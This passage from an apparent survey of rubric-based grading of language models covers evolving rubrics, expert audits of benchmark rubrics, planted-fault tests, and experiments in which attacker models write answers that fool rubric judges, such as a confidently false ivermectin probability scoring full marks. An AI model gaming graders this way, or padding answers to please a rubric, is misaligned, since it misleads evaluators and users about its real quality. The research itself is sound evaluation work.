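| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
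| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

The method sets each criterion's weight to its utility, with a minimum of 0.01. When a rubric has at least four criteria, the method deletes any that stay in the bottom quarter for three rounds in a row.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a woman in her third trimester of pregnancy with persistent headaches, which can be a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The Good response recommends a same-day assessment with blood-pressure and urine tests. The Normal one suggests rest, fluids and contacting a clinician if the headaches persist. The Bad one attributes the headaches to stress or hormones and suggests a painkiller. Over several revisions, a broad criterion about seeing a clinician turns into specific ones about urgency, tests and warning signs. In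 this case the ranking is medically sensible, so criteria that agree with it are useful.

### The circularity

The labels come from the current rubric, so a high utility shows only that a new criterion agrees with the old ones. Suppose most existing criteria for the headache question ask for additional information. The longest response will then tend to rank as Good and the shortest as Bad. A new criterion that rewards listing many possible causes could score 1, 0.5 and 0, for a utility of 0.67. Now suppose only the shortest response opens by telling the woman to see a doctor today. A criterion for that advice would score 0, 0 and 1, so its utility would be zero and the method might eventually delete it. The new weights would then make the next ranking favour length even more.

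As a partial defence, SERPO rejects any new criterion whose correlation with length is above 0.75 once a question's rubric is full, at 15 criteria. This would not catch a weaker preference for length or a preference for something else, such as a confident tone.

RACE has a similar weakness. When a rubric fails to clearly separate a varied group of responses, the method treats the highest-scoring response as better and the lowest-scoring one as worse. It then rewards new rubrics for reproducing that order, even though the order comes from the rubric that just failed. In about 5% of cases the two scores differed by less than 0.025, and a fixed rule breaks exact ties.

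*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) can rank responses by when they were produced, treating a response from the current model as better than one from 20 to 100 training steps earlier. This ranking is correct only if training has improved the responses, and training depends on the rubric. If the model has learned to pad its answers, the later response will be longer, and a criterion that rewards length will appear to work.

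RLCER avoids this particular loop because a rubric cannot change the answer key. A criterion that favours long reasoning is kept only if longer attempts at that problem are more often correct, whether for a good reason or by chance.

The main reply to the circularity objection is that SERPO's models also improved on tests that played no part in their training. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on HealthBench and ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions. They then tested the HealthBench models on MedQA and the ResearchQA models on GPQA-Diamond, both multiple-choice tests with answer keys. For HealthBench and ResearchQA, GPT-5.1 graded the responses with the official rubrics.

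| Test | Smaller model, before | After | Larger model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 32.3 | 49.8 | 44.7 | 65.3 |
| ResearchQA | 57.3 | 77.6 | 68.6 | 83.2 |
| MedQA | 53.8 | 54.7 | 69.8 | 71.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 53.0 | 59.1 | 70.2 | 72.2 |

These results suggest that the rubric had not drifted far from the target quality. But the gains are much smaller on the tests that need no judge, although those tests measure knowledge and reasoning that rubric training may not improve much. GPT-5.1 could also share some preferences with the model that wrote the criteria.

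The length figures are evidence against a runaway preference for long answers. Training with the changing rubric made the smaller model's responses 1.38 times as long, compared with 2.29 times for a fixed rubric. The fixed rubric also led to a lower HealthBench score, 43.5, but it did slightly better on another medical benchmark, LLMEval-Med, by 63.6 to 62.5. Changing the rubric helped on the questions used for training but not on every related test.

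### What counts of criteria measure

Many evolution analyses describe the text of the criteria. Li and colleagues generated rubrics for 100 fixed prompts and classified the criteria with simple text rules. A criterion of 40 characters or fewer counted as "label-only", on the assumption that it names a topic without saying what to check. For example, for a task with a required keyword, the untrained model wrote "Keyword Frequency", while the trained model specified that each paragraph must use the word "innovation" at least twice.

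Label-only criteria made up 21.9% of the untrained model's criteria and 0.3% of the trained model's. Chen and colleagues used the same 40-character limit to analyse RACE and their reproduction of EvoLM. In the table, "specific" criteria include a concrete expected value such as a number.

| Rubric writer | Criteria per rubric | Average length in characters | Label-only | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
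| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 57 | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| EvoLM, step 100 | 3.7 | 59 | 23.5% | 6.9% |
| EvoLM, step 1,000 | 3.0 | 112 | 0.3% | 19.3% |
| EvoLM reproduced by the RACE team, step 1,000 | 5.2 | 60 | 11.8% | 14.5% |
| RACE, step 50 | 5.5 | 57 | 20.9% | 10.1% |
| RACE, step 700 | 5.0 | 63 | 9.9% | 18.0% |

The original EvoLM run and its reproduction differ greatly, even though both used Qwen3-8B and 1,000 steps. RACE has fewer label-only criteria than the reproduction but far more than the original, so whether it does better on this measure depends on the run used for comparison.

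Chen and colleagues caution that these statistics describe a rubric's form and do not directly measure whether it distinguishes between responses. They also measure form crudely. "The answer is 144" has 17 characters and would count as a label, although a judge could easily check it. "Accuracy of the multistep blood coagulation process", from an early EvoLM rubric, has 51 characters and would not count as one, although it leaves out what an accurate account would contain.

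Specific wording can also be wrong or ambiguous. One EvoLM prompt asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The answer is 144. Halfway through training, the main criterion gave this answer but added that it equals "the square of half the perimeter divided by 2", which could mean (24/2)², or 144, but could also mean 24²/2, or 288. A criterion with the wrong area would still have counted as specific.

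A rubric's form and its usefulness can change independently. When Li and colleagues ran their own version of RLCER, the share of label-only criteria rose from 15.3% to 28.1% during training. In the original RLCER experiments, the criteria came to correlate better with correct answers. These were different runs, but neither measure can replace the other. When the EvoLM team tried a simpler reward for the rubric writer, only 23% of rubrics had a valid format, compared with 99% under the full method. The models trained with these rubrics averaged 69.5% and 69.3%, respectively, on the same benchmarks.

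A better test is whether the new rubrics rank responses more accurately. Li and colleagues compared rankings from generated rubrics with rankings from HealthBench's expert rubrics, which EvoLM had not used in training. The untrained model's rubrics agreed with the expert rubrics on 53.0% of response pairs, and the trained model's agreed on 58.4%. Guessing would give about 50%. Training improved the rubrics only modestly, even though label-only criteria had nearly disappeared.

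### Reading the criteria themselves

Reading the revisions can reveal problems that counting them does not. Wang and colleagues describe an audit procedure for SERPO in which a reviewer replays the stored responses, the active and deleted criteria, their utilities and their contributions to the reward. The reviewer checks whether the new criteria are relevant and agree with the official rubric, which the method had no access to. For medical questions, the reviewer also checks how the criteria handle emergencies and unsafe treatments.

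The procedure also covers deleted criteria, including those that reversed the Good–Normal–Bad order. Harm from the circularity would be visible here, because a sound criterion that contradicted a biased ranking would be among those deleted. Wang and colleagues describe the procedure and give the headache example, but do not report how many criteria passed or failed.

*EvoRubric* adds a meta-verifier, a frozen copy of the original model that rejects proposed criteria if they contain factual errors, make unsupported demands or repeat existing ones. The method also compares four sets of proposed criteria and favours sets whose scores agree with those of the others. The same model writes all four sets, so they can agree because they share a mistake.

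Human reviewers, who are outside this loop, audited 20 medical prompts over four passes through the training data. They reportedly found factual conflicts at a rate of 15.63% without the meta-verifier and 2.55% with it. This difference would suggest that the meta-verifier can catch many errors even though it is a copy of the model that writes the criteria. However, 20 prompts is a small sample, and a factually correct criterion can still be irrelevant or give too much weight to a minor point.

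A history of revisions can show when a criterion appeared or vanished and which rule caused the change, but showing that the later rubric is better requires an independent standard, such as an answer key, an expert ranking or the user's original request. In one of EvoLM's examples, a user asks for a 500-word article with three titled sections, each containing a set number of placeholders for anecdotes, quotations or scenarios. At step 100, the rubric has a criterion for word count, worth 10% of the score. By step 1,000, three longer and more detailed criteria account for the whole score. None of them mentions word count, so a 2,000-word article could receive full marks.

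## Case studies and expert audits of samples

The rubric that lost its word limit is a case study, an example that someone picked because it illustrates a point. One case proves that a fault can occur, and a detailed one can show how it arises. The SQL request, for instance, showed how a demand for full coverage led a judge to prefer a false claim. But no case study can show how common a fault is. A successful example, such as SERPO's criteria for headaches in pregnancy, doesn't show that faults are rare either, because whoever chose it may have passed over many failures.

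Estimating a fault rate requires a sample audit. Researchers select cases by a rule that ignores their apparent quality, examine all of them and count the faults.

### Claw-Eval's audit of 180 tasks

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, audited the rubrics of their own benchmark for AI agents that carry out multi-step work with tools such as email, calendars and files. The benchmark has 300 tasks and 2,159 criteria. Programs check some criteria, such as whether a file exists, and a language model judges the rest. The team drew a stratified sample of 180 tasks from those with model-judged criteria: 100 general office tasks, 50 multimodal tasks involving video, images or documents, and 30 multi-turn consultations with a simulated client.

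Two senior PhD students in computer science reviewed each task separately, without seeing the automatic grade, and then settled their differences by discussion. They read the task, the full rubric and the evidence available to the judge, including logs of the agent's actions. They answered three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the rubric match the ability that the task should measure?
- Does it adequately cover the key conditions for success?
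- Do its criteria rely on evidence that the judge actually has?

| Rubrics that passed | General (100 tasks) | Multimodal (50 tasks) | Multi-turn (30 tasks) | All 180 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the intended ability | 95.0% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| Covers the key conditions | 98.0% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| Relies on available evidence | 98.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% |

Ten rubrics failed on alignment, seven on coverage and five on evidence. Ye and colleagues describe most of the problems as borderline, such as unclear rules for partial credit. These problems remained even though a second author had reviewed every task and the team had tried each one on several models.

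If the 180 tasks were a random sample, 10 failures would put the true rate of misaligned rubrics below about 9% with 95% confidence. Ye and colleagues don't say whether they chose tasks at random within each group.

The auditors' expertise is a bigger concern. The consultations cover subjects such as children's medication, labour law and earthquake-resistant design. A computer scientist can tell whether a log contains the evidence for a criterion, but may not notice that a rubric on children's medication omits a dangerous drug interaction.

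### What zero faults would prove

Suppose the auditors had found no faults at all. If a share p of all rubrics were faulty, the chance of drawing n sound ones in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The bound is 1.65% for 180 cases and 13.9% for 20. Even if the 20-prompt audit of EvoRubric had found no faults, they could have affected up to about one prompt in seven. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 fault-free cases.

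For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the shortcut 3/n, which gives 1.67% for 180 cases. It also warns that finding no events does not show that none occur, and advises readers to ask how thorough the search was.

The calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is random sampling. If a team audits the tasks it knows best, the formula doesn't apply.

The bound also assumes that the auditors catch every fault. If they notice each fault only half the time, the bound for 180 clean cases doubles to 3.3%. If they can't recognise a certain kind of fault at all, a clean audit puts no limit on how common it could be.

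Finally, the bound holds only while the conditions of use stay the same, so it no longer applies once a model trains against the rubric or the type of task changes.

*Missing data as data* points out that a sample that includes most of the population can support a stronger claim. Claw-Eval has only 300 tasks. If three of them had faulty rubrics, a random sample of 180 would miss all three about 6% of the time, and if four did, it would miss all four about 2.5% of the time. A clean audit would therefore limit the faults to three tasks, or 1% of the benchmark, with 95% confidence. For new tasks written in the same way, the bound would still be 1.65%.

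### Fault rates in medical rubrics

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) avoided sampling error on their main benchmark, HealthBench Professional, by labelling all of it. The benchmark has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria, which physicians wrote and vetted. Language models did the labelling, checking for the eight faults in RIFT, a published list of ways rubrics fail. The table compares the fault rates from the main model, GPT-5.4, with those from a majority vote of five model judges.

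| Fault | GPT-5.4 | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective or needlessly strict | 65.4% of criteria | 55.9% |
| Subjective wording | 40.7% of criteria | 16.4% |
| Several requirements in one item | 29.6% of criteria | 11.3% |
| Factual check without enough reference information | 23.3% of criteria | 20.6% |
| A requirement implied by the prompt is missing | 97.7% of conversations | 89.1% |

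The rates depended heavily on the judge. The share of rubrics that a response could game ranged from 1.6% to 41.9% across the five judges. Pairs of judges agreed little on which items were faulty, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the fault. Models agreed far better, at 0.74 to 0.88, on whether a response met a given criterion.

One model labelled 43.9% of all 5,262 criteria in MentalHealthBench as misaligned or too rigid, and identified a missing requirement in 64.0% of conversations. Three models each reviewed 903 criteria from LiveMedBench and classified 3.8%, 5.6% and 15.9% of them as combining several requirements.

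By contrast, Claw-Eval's auditors found inadequate coverage in only 3.9% of tasks. The benchmarks differ, but so do the definitions of inadequate coverage, and the rates mean little without them. Claw-Eval's auditors asked about "key success conditions", whereas RIFT counts the omission of any checkable requirement that the prompt implies. HealthBench Professional averages 2.2 criteria per conversation, so most of its rubrics could hardly pass RIFT's stricter test.

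Dixit and Hosseini also tested whether one of these faults affects scores. They split every criterion that asked for "at least one of" or "all of the following" into separate criteria, then graded the same responses again. For example, a criterion awarding six points for mentioning at least one of three treatments would become three criteria worth two points each. This lowered the average scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points and left their ranking unchanged. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a physician may have intended one treatment to be enough. The experiment shows that the wording affects scores, but a physician would have to judge which version is right.

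### When auditors disagree

Human experts also disagree when they apply rubrics. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians judged whether a response met a criterion, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. Differences in how harshly physicians grade explain little of this, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points.

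Most of the disagreement was specific to the case and hard to predict. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving auditors fuller information may therefore help more than replacing them, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

Raw agreement can also mislead when faults are rare. Suppose two auditors each flag 10 of 180 rubrics but never the same one. They agree on 160 rubrics, or 89%, even though they agree on none of the faults. Ye and colleagues published only the labels settled after discussion, so readers can't tell how often their auditors initially flagged the same rubrics.

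The result of an audit also depends on what the auditors are asked. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts wrote their own rubrics and also reviewed automatically generated ones. They rated 96% of the generated rubrics as closely aligned with their own or different but valid. Yet the experts' own rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria and differed from one another by an average of 3.6. On one case, experts with different rubrics gave scores ranging from 0% to 100%. Experts may approve a rubric quite unlike the one they would have written, so their approval is a weak test of whether it contains the right criteria.

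Some audits rely on a single person. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), which evaluates AI systems that write research reports, the first author, a finance graduate student, labelled 300 decisions without seeing the model judges' verdicts. The labels matched one judge's verdicts 74.3% of the time and another's 71.7%. The sample deliberately included extra cases on which the judges disagreed, so these figures don't estimate agreement across the whole benchmark. *RubricAtlas* states that the audit is not independent expert validation.

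### Faults that experts miss together

Agreement between auditors does not protect against a mistake they all make. One example comes from programming, where test suites serve as rubrics. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark built by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, of which OpenAI kept 500.

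OpenAI later re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). That rate applies only to problems chosen because o3 struggled with them, but the 82 problems alone mean that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems have serious faults.

In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. A correct solution that uses another name fails. The original solution used that name, so a reviewer who compared that solution with the tests would see no conflict.

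OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter that read model attempts flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. Engineers judged 249 tasks broken (34.1% of the benchmark), while a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither would have found broken tasks that the filter missed.

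Medical experts can also share blind spots. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, found that rubrics on several medical benchmarks, including physician-written ones, often gave a response the same score after the team inserted a clinical error. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object more broadly that medical AI research often treats human opinion as the truth even when better evidence exists. If the physicians who write a rubric share a mistaken belief with those who audit it, the auditors will approve the mistake.

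### Reading a rubric against several attempts

Failed attempts drew attention to the faults in SWE-bench Verified that expert review had missed. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, turn this into a method for checking rubrics. In their invented example, a user wants a Total column added to the third-quarter sheet of a sales workbook, with the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric has three criteria, which seem to cover the request:

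| Criterion | Attempt 1: live formulas | Attempt 2: typed constants | Attempt 3: live formulas, but restyles a header on another sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sheet has a column labelled Total | Met | Met | Met |
| Each total equals the sum of its row | Met | Met | Met |
| No other sheet is modified | Met | Met | Depends on the judge |

The first two attempts get the same score, but if the user later corrects a sales figure, the total updates only in the first. No criterion covers this difference, and someone reading the rubric alone could easily overlook it because every number is correct. The third attempt shows that the rubric doesn't specify whether a change of style counts as a modification.

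RubricCraft automates the comparison. Several AI agents attempt the task, and another grades every attempt on every criterion and cites its evidence. An analyser then looks for four patterns:

- A criterion may be unfair if attempts that do what the user asked still fail it.
- The rubric may be incomplete if attempts differ in an important way that no criterion covers.
- A criterion is too vague to check if its verdict changes when the judge repeats the test or sees a reworded version.
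- A criterion does not separate the attempts if all of them get the same verdict. This is only a warning, because every attempt may rightly satisfy a safety requirement.

Another agent edits the rubric, and the process repeats. Comparing attempts reveals a difference, but someone still has to decide whether it matters, for instance whether the user would prefer formulas to constants.

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the method on 259 spreadsheet tasks. They revised the same initial rubrics in two ways, using attempts from one model or from three. The first approach changed 30 rubrics and the second changed 29, with only nine in common. AI reviewers audited 19 of the 20 rubrics that only the three-model approach had changed, and judged 11 better, four worse and four neutral. They also found that the benchmark's reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. The audit is evidence that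 varied attempts expose faults that a single attempt misses, but the reviewers were not human experts, and the team tested the rubrics on the same attempts it had used to revise them.

The revisions also made the rubrics more lenient. On average, the rubrics revised with three models passed 40.6% of one model's outputs that differed substantially from the reference solutions, compared with 32.7% for the initial rubrics. Some of this leniency is legitimate, because some references were wrong. But in at least one case the revised rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made. In the sales example, if every attempt had typed in constants, the comparison would have shown no difference and the missing criterion would have gone unnoticed.

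## Controlled tests with planted faults and altered inputs

An ordinary audit can't show how many faults the auditor missed, because the total number of faults is unknown. Researchers can measure how often an auditor misses faults by planting some themselves. Suppose they damage 50 sound rubrics, mix them with 50 undamaged ones and give all 100 to an auditor, who flags 30 of the damaged rubrics and 5 of the others. The auditor's detection rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%.

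These rates can correct the result of an ordinary audit. If a share p of rubrics is faulty, an auditor with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f will flag a share q, where

$$q = pd + (1-p)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{d-f}.$$

If the same auditor flags 25% of a new set of rubrics, the estimated share of faulty ones is (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10), or 30%. The correction works only if natural faults are as easy to notice as planted ones.

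Programmers use a similar technique called mutation testing, in which they insert bugs into a program and count how many its test suite catches. *Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to rubrics, treating the response as the program and the rubric as the test suite. Damaging a response tests the rubric and its judge. Researchers can also damage the rubric itself to test methods for auditing rubrics.

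### Damaging the rubric

Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, compiled the list of faults that Dixit and Hosseini applied to medical benchmarks. Qi's team began with 85 rubrics from five collections, two written by people and three generated by models. Three experts reviewed every rubric, producing 255 annotations. In the first of four rounds, the experts wrote free-form criticisms and GPT-5.2 drafted a list of faults from them. The experts then applied the list to more rubrics, noted problems it didn't cover and revised it. They stopped when further rubrics revealed no new kinds of fault.

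The first version of the list has eight rubric faults. Pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of labels, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.64. Aich, Qi and colleagues later revised the list to nine faults by splitting "misaligned or rigid" into two, adding wrong weights, and dropping "low signal", the fault of giving similar scores to responses of very different quality.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
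| Subjective language | A summary earns ten points for being clear and detailed enough |
| Ungrounded verification | The totals of 30 invoices must be correct, but the judge has no answer key |
| Several requirements in one item | One ten-point item covers accuracy, clarity, brevity and interest |
| Missing criteria | The task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
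| Rigid | A program that reads a data file must use one particular library |
| Redundant criteria | Three items reward clear writing in different words |
| Hackable | A recommendation must list ten advantages and ten drawbacks, relevant or not |
| Misaligned | A haiku about winter must cite five academic sources |
| Wrong weights | A decision memo earns five points for its filename and one for the right decision |

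The team planted faults in 60 expert-written rubrics for office work and command-line tasks. A program picked criteria at random, and for most faults a language model then rewrote them. To make a criterion hackable, for instance, the model replaced the real requirement with something easy to fake, such as a keyword or a minimum length. This produced 720 damaged rubrics, each with one of eight faults. The damage affected about half the criteria in 480 of them and a different share in the other 240. A separate experiment covered wrong weights.

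The team computed 17 measurements for each rubric. Several use the content validity ratio, a measure from personnel testing:

$$\mathrm{CVR}=\frac{n_e-N/2}{N/2}$$

N is the number of people on a panel, and n_e is the number who consider a criterion essential. The ratio is 0.6 if four of five people consider it essential and −0.6 if only one does. In this study, a language model simulated the panel.

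A linear classifier then used the measurements to name the planted fault. It was right 75.0% of the time on tasks it had not seen in training, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the fault directly, was right 56.7% of the time.

This comparison favours the classifier, which used the difference between each damaged rubric and its original. Claude saw only one rubric and could also answer that nothing was wrong with it. Real auditors don't have the undamaged original either, so 75% is not the detection rate of a realistic audit. Every rubric behind the 75% had a fault, so the figure does not measure false alarms.

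The experiment is more useful as a test of the measurements themselves. Merging two criteria into one makes a rubric worse, because a response can no longer earn partial credit. Yet merging raised the average relevance of the criteria, since a merged criterion covers more of the task. A developer who rewarded a rubric-writing model for average relevance would therefore encourage it to merge criteria. In the experiment on weights, the team moved points from essential criteria to inessential ones without changing any wording. Across the 105 rubrics damaged this way, 16 of the 17 measurements did not change, so an auditor who relied on those 16 would have passed every rubric.

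Aich and colleagues acknowledge that they planted one fault at a time, while real rubrics fail in subtler and overlapping ways. Overlap is common. Adding up the fault rates reported in the first version gives an average of 2.8 kinds of fault per human-written rubric and 3.3 per generated one. Some combinations could cancel out. In the experiment, vague wording slightly lowered average relevance and merging raised it, so a rubric with both might look normal on that measure.

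### Damaging the response

In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu took answers already scored on HealthBench and on WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. They reversed the meaning of some sentences, deleted others or added irrelevant ones, and measured how the score changed as they altered a larger share of the answer.

Reversing sentences lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If scores run from 0 to 1, a slope of −0.38 means that reversing another tenth of the sentences lowers the score by about four points out of 100. Irrelevant text had much less effect, and the team often had to alter more than 35% of sentences before the score fell by a quarter. The plain-language summary of *RubricRobustness* treats this as a blind spot, on the principle that any damage to an answer should lower its score. That seems right for an emergency,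 where padding could hide the advice to call for help. For a non-urgent question about diet, a rubric's author might reasonably not penalise a digression.

Reversing whole sentences is a crude change, since a dangerous medical error can be a single wrong number. Farrow and colleagues used a model to plant errors of 13 kinds, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and false reassurance, in answers by OpenAI's o3 model. An error designed to violate a particular criterion mainly tests whether the judge applies that criterion. Because the model planting the errors did not see the rubric, these errors also test whether any criterion covers them.

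Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked 117 of the damaged HealthBench answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Ties between the original and damaged answers were nevertheless the most common result. The team summarised the comparisons with a paired AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=W+\tfrac{1}{2}T$$

The score is W + T/2, where W is the share of pairs in which the original scores higher than the damaged version and T is the share of ties. A rubric that cannot tell the two apart gets 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599, which means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than the damaged version. The original won most of its comparisons for just three of the 13 kinds of error.

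Rubrics often had criteria for failing to refer an urgent case or recommending the wrong treatment, but few covered the exact dose or numerical threshold that an error might change. Clinicians agreed that dosage and threshold errors mattered, yet the rubrics were especially poor at detecting them. A more capable judge would be of limited help, because the criteria would still not mention the altered fact. Regrading with two other judge models also produced more ties than wins or losses.

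### Agreement does not prevent deception

Accidental errors are not the only threat, because someone who has read the rubric can write specifically to exploit it. Roy and colleagues therefore include an attack in their audit, which has four parts:

- **Structural adequacy:** three models vote on five properties of each criterion, such as whether it measures a single behaviour and whether a judge could check it from the response.
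- **Reliability:** Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between three judge models. Other tests run the same judge again or paraphrase the rubric.
- **Preference fit:** a judge uses the rubric to predict which of two responses people preferred. The audit also measures how many criteria apply to a typical prompt and how many distinct qualities they cover.
- **Adversarial robustness:** a model writes 500 responses per criterion that aim to score well while defeating its purpose. An attack succeeds if the judge gives it at least 7 out of 10 and a separate verifier model, which does not see the score, confirms the violation. The share that succeed is the Verified Fool Rate.

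The table gives averages over four collections of human preferences.

| Method that wrote the rubric | Agreement (alpha) | Preferred response chosen | Verified Fool Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| AutoRule | 0.513 | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| PReMISE, before repairs | 0.531 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| CritiQ | 0.358 | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 68.7% | 29.7% |

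The three judges agreed with each other almost as much when using Inverse CAI's rubrics as when using AgentEval's, but attackers fooled them far more often with Inverse CAI's. With Auto-Rubric, the judges agreed least and attackers succeeded least. Agreement doesn't protect against an attack that fools all three judges, such as when they all accept the invented 60-day return period.

Preference fit also gives little indication of how vulnerable a rubric is to attack. Inverse CAI and Auto-Rubric differ by only 1.2 percentage points in how often they help a judge choose the preferred response, but attackers succeed 22 points less often against Auto-Rubric. This may be because a criterion that rarely applies is hard to score well on by any means. On the one collection where the team measured it, each Auto-Rubric criterion applied to only about 3% of prompts on average.

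Roy and colleagues also used successful attacks to repair the PReMISE rubrics, for example by capping the score in certain cases or stating what the judge should not reward. This reduced the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha fell only from 0.531 to 0.519. When they allowed alpha to fall to 0.488, the fool rate dropped to 29.9%.

The paper describes the fool rate as a lower bound on exploitability, since stronger attackers might succeed more often. But human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of a sample of exploits that the verifier reported, so some apparent successes are false alarms and the rate could overstate exploitability.

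### Questions that the evidence cannot answer

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, built a test in which a confident answer is always wrong. Each of 169 tasks supplies a few documents and asks for a conclusion that they do not support. A certificate lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and what it may not claim. The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate.
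2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer to maximise the score.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores this answer and a prepared honest one.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the attacker's answer against the certificate.

The attack succeeds if it scores at least as high as the honest answer and violates the certificate.

One task is to give the exact probability that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about patients in hospital. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet awarded 20 points for answering 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant no chance of a benefit. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, explaining that the documents contain no such probability, scored 36.

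With rubrics from eleven models, attacks succeeded on between 8% (Claude Opus 5) and 26% (GPT-5.4 mini) of 150 tasks. On 45 harder tasks, selected because attackers had beaten at least two of three reference models, the range was 36% to 98%. No attacks succeeded on these 45 tasks when the rubrics were written from the certificates. This shows that better criteria can defeat these attacks, but the result partly follows from the test's design, because the final check uses the same certificates.

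A generic rubric that rewarded decisive answers and penalised hedging lost 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn what to write from specific criteria, while Farrow and colleagues found that specific criteria were better at catching planted medical errors. Both can be true, because a criterion that states the correct dose exposes a wrong one, but an answer can also earn credit by repeating a mistaken conclusion stated in a criterion.

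Even in this test, the measured rate of exploitation depends partly on which model checks the attacks, so the rate is hard to interpret unless that model is named. The team kept 45 rubrics, their attacks and their scores fixed and changed only the model that compared the attacks with the certificates. The attacks' success rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two models also found all 15 violations that Claude found, but that does not establish which model was right about the rest. In an earlier check, one of the benchmark's creators agreed with Claude on 38 of 40 answers, but this was a small sample with a single rater.

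The results were less severe without an attacker. A model that had not seen the rubric wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 hard tasks, and the team chose the highest-scoring answer for each task. The chosen answer was honest in all 13 tasks that had at least one honest answer, but the other five tasks had none. As a result, 27.8% of the chosen answers violated the certificate, compared with 44.4% under random choice. A rubric can thus improve the selection of ordinary answers and still be easy to exploit.

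### Predicting the verdict without the response

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge's verdicts could be predicted without the response. They collected verdicts from a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on answers from four models, with roughly 43,000 HealthBench criteria for each model. They then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the wording of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria, was between 0.80 and 0.88. Always predicting the same verdict would score 0.50.

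Even a perfect judge could produce this result. If 95% of answers meet a criterion about recommending a doctor and 5% meet one about naming a rare drug interaction, anyone who knows these rates can guess most verdicts without reading an answer. The classifier may have learned which criteria are hard to meet.

To address this explanation, Bagaria and colleagues had another small model, Mistral-7B, write two responses for each of about 500 criteria, one intended to meet the criterion and the other to violate it. The judge gave both expected verdicts in 37.7% of 493 valid pairs, gave both responses the same verdict in 44.4%, and reversed the verdicts in 17.8%. Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both right in 25% of pairs and reverse them in another 25%, so the judge was responding to the text, but weakly. Some of the errors may be Mistral's, although the team inspected the pairs.

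The researchers also kept the response fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. These figures are harder to interpret because an unchanged verdict can be correct. If the criterion "recommends a blood test" becomes "advises against a blood test", an answer that never mentions blood tests meets neither version. In most cases where the verdict did not change, the judge found both versions unmet.

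Sharma and colleagues found that graders responded strongly to reversed sentences, so the weakness may lie more in this small judge than in rubrics in general. It is still a reason to run a reversal test on any judge before trusting its marks.

### From planted faults to natural ones

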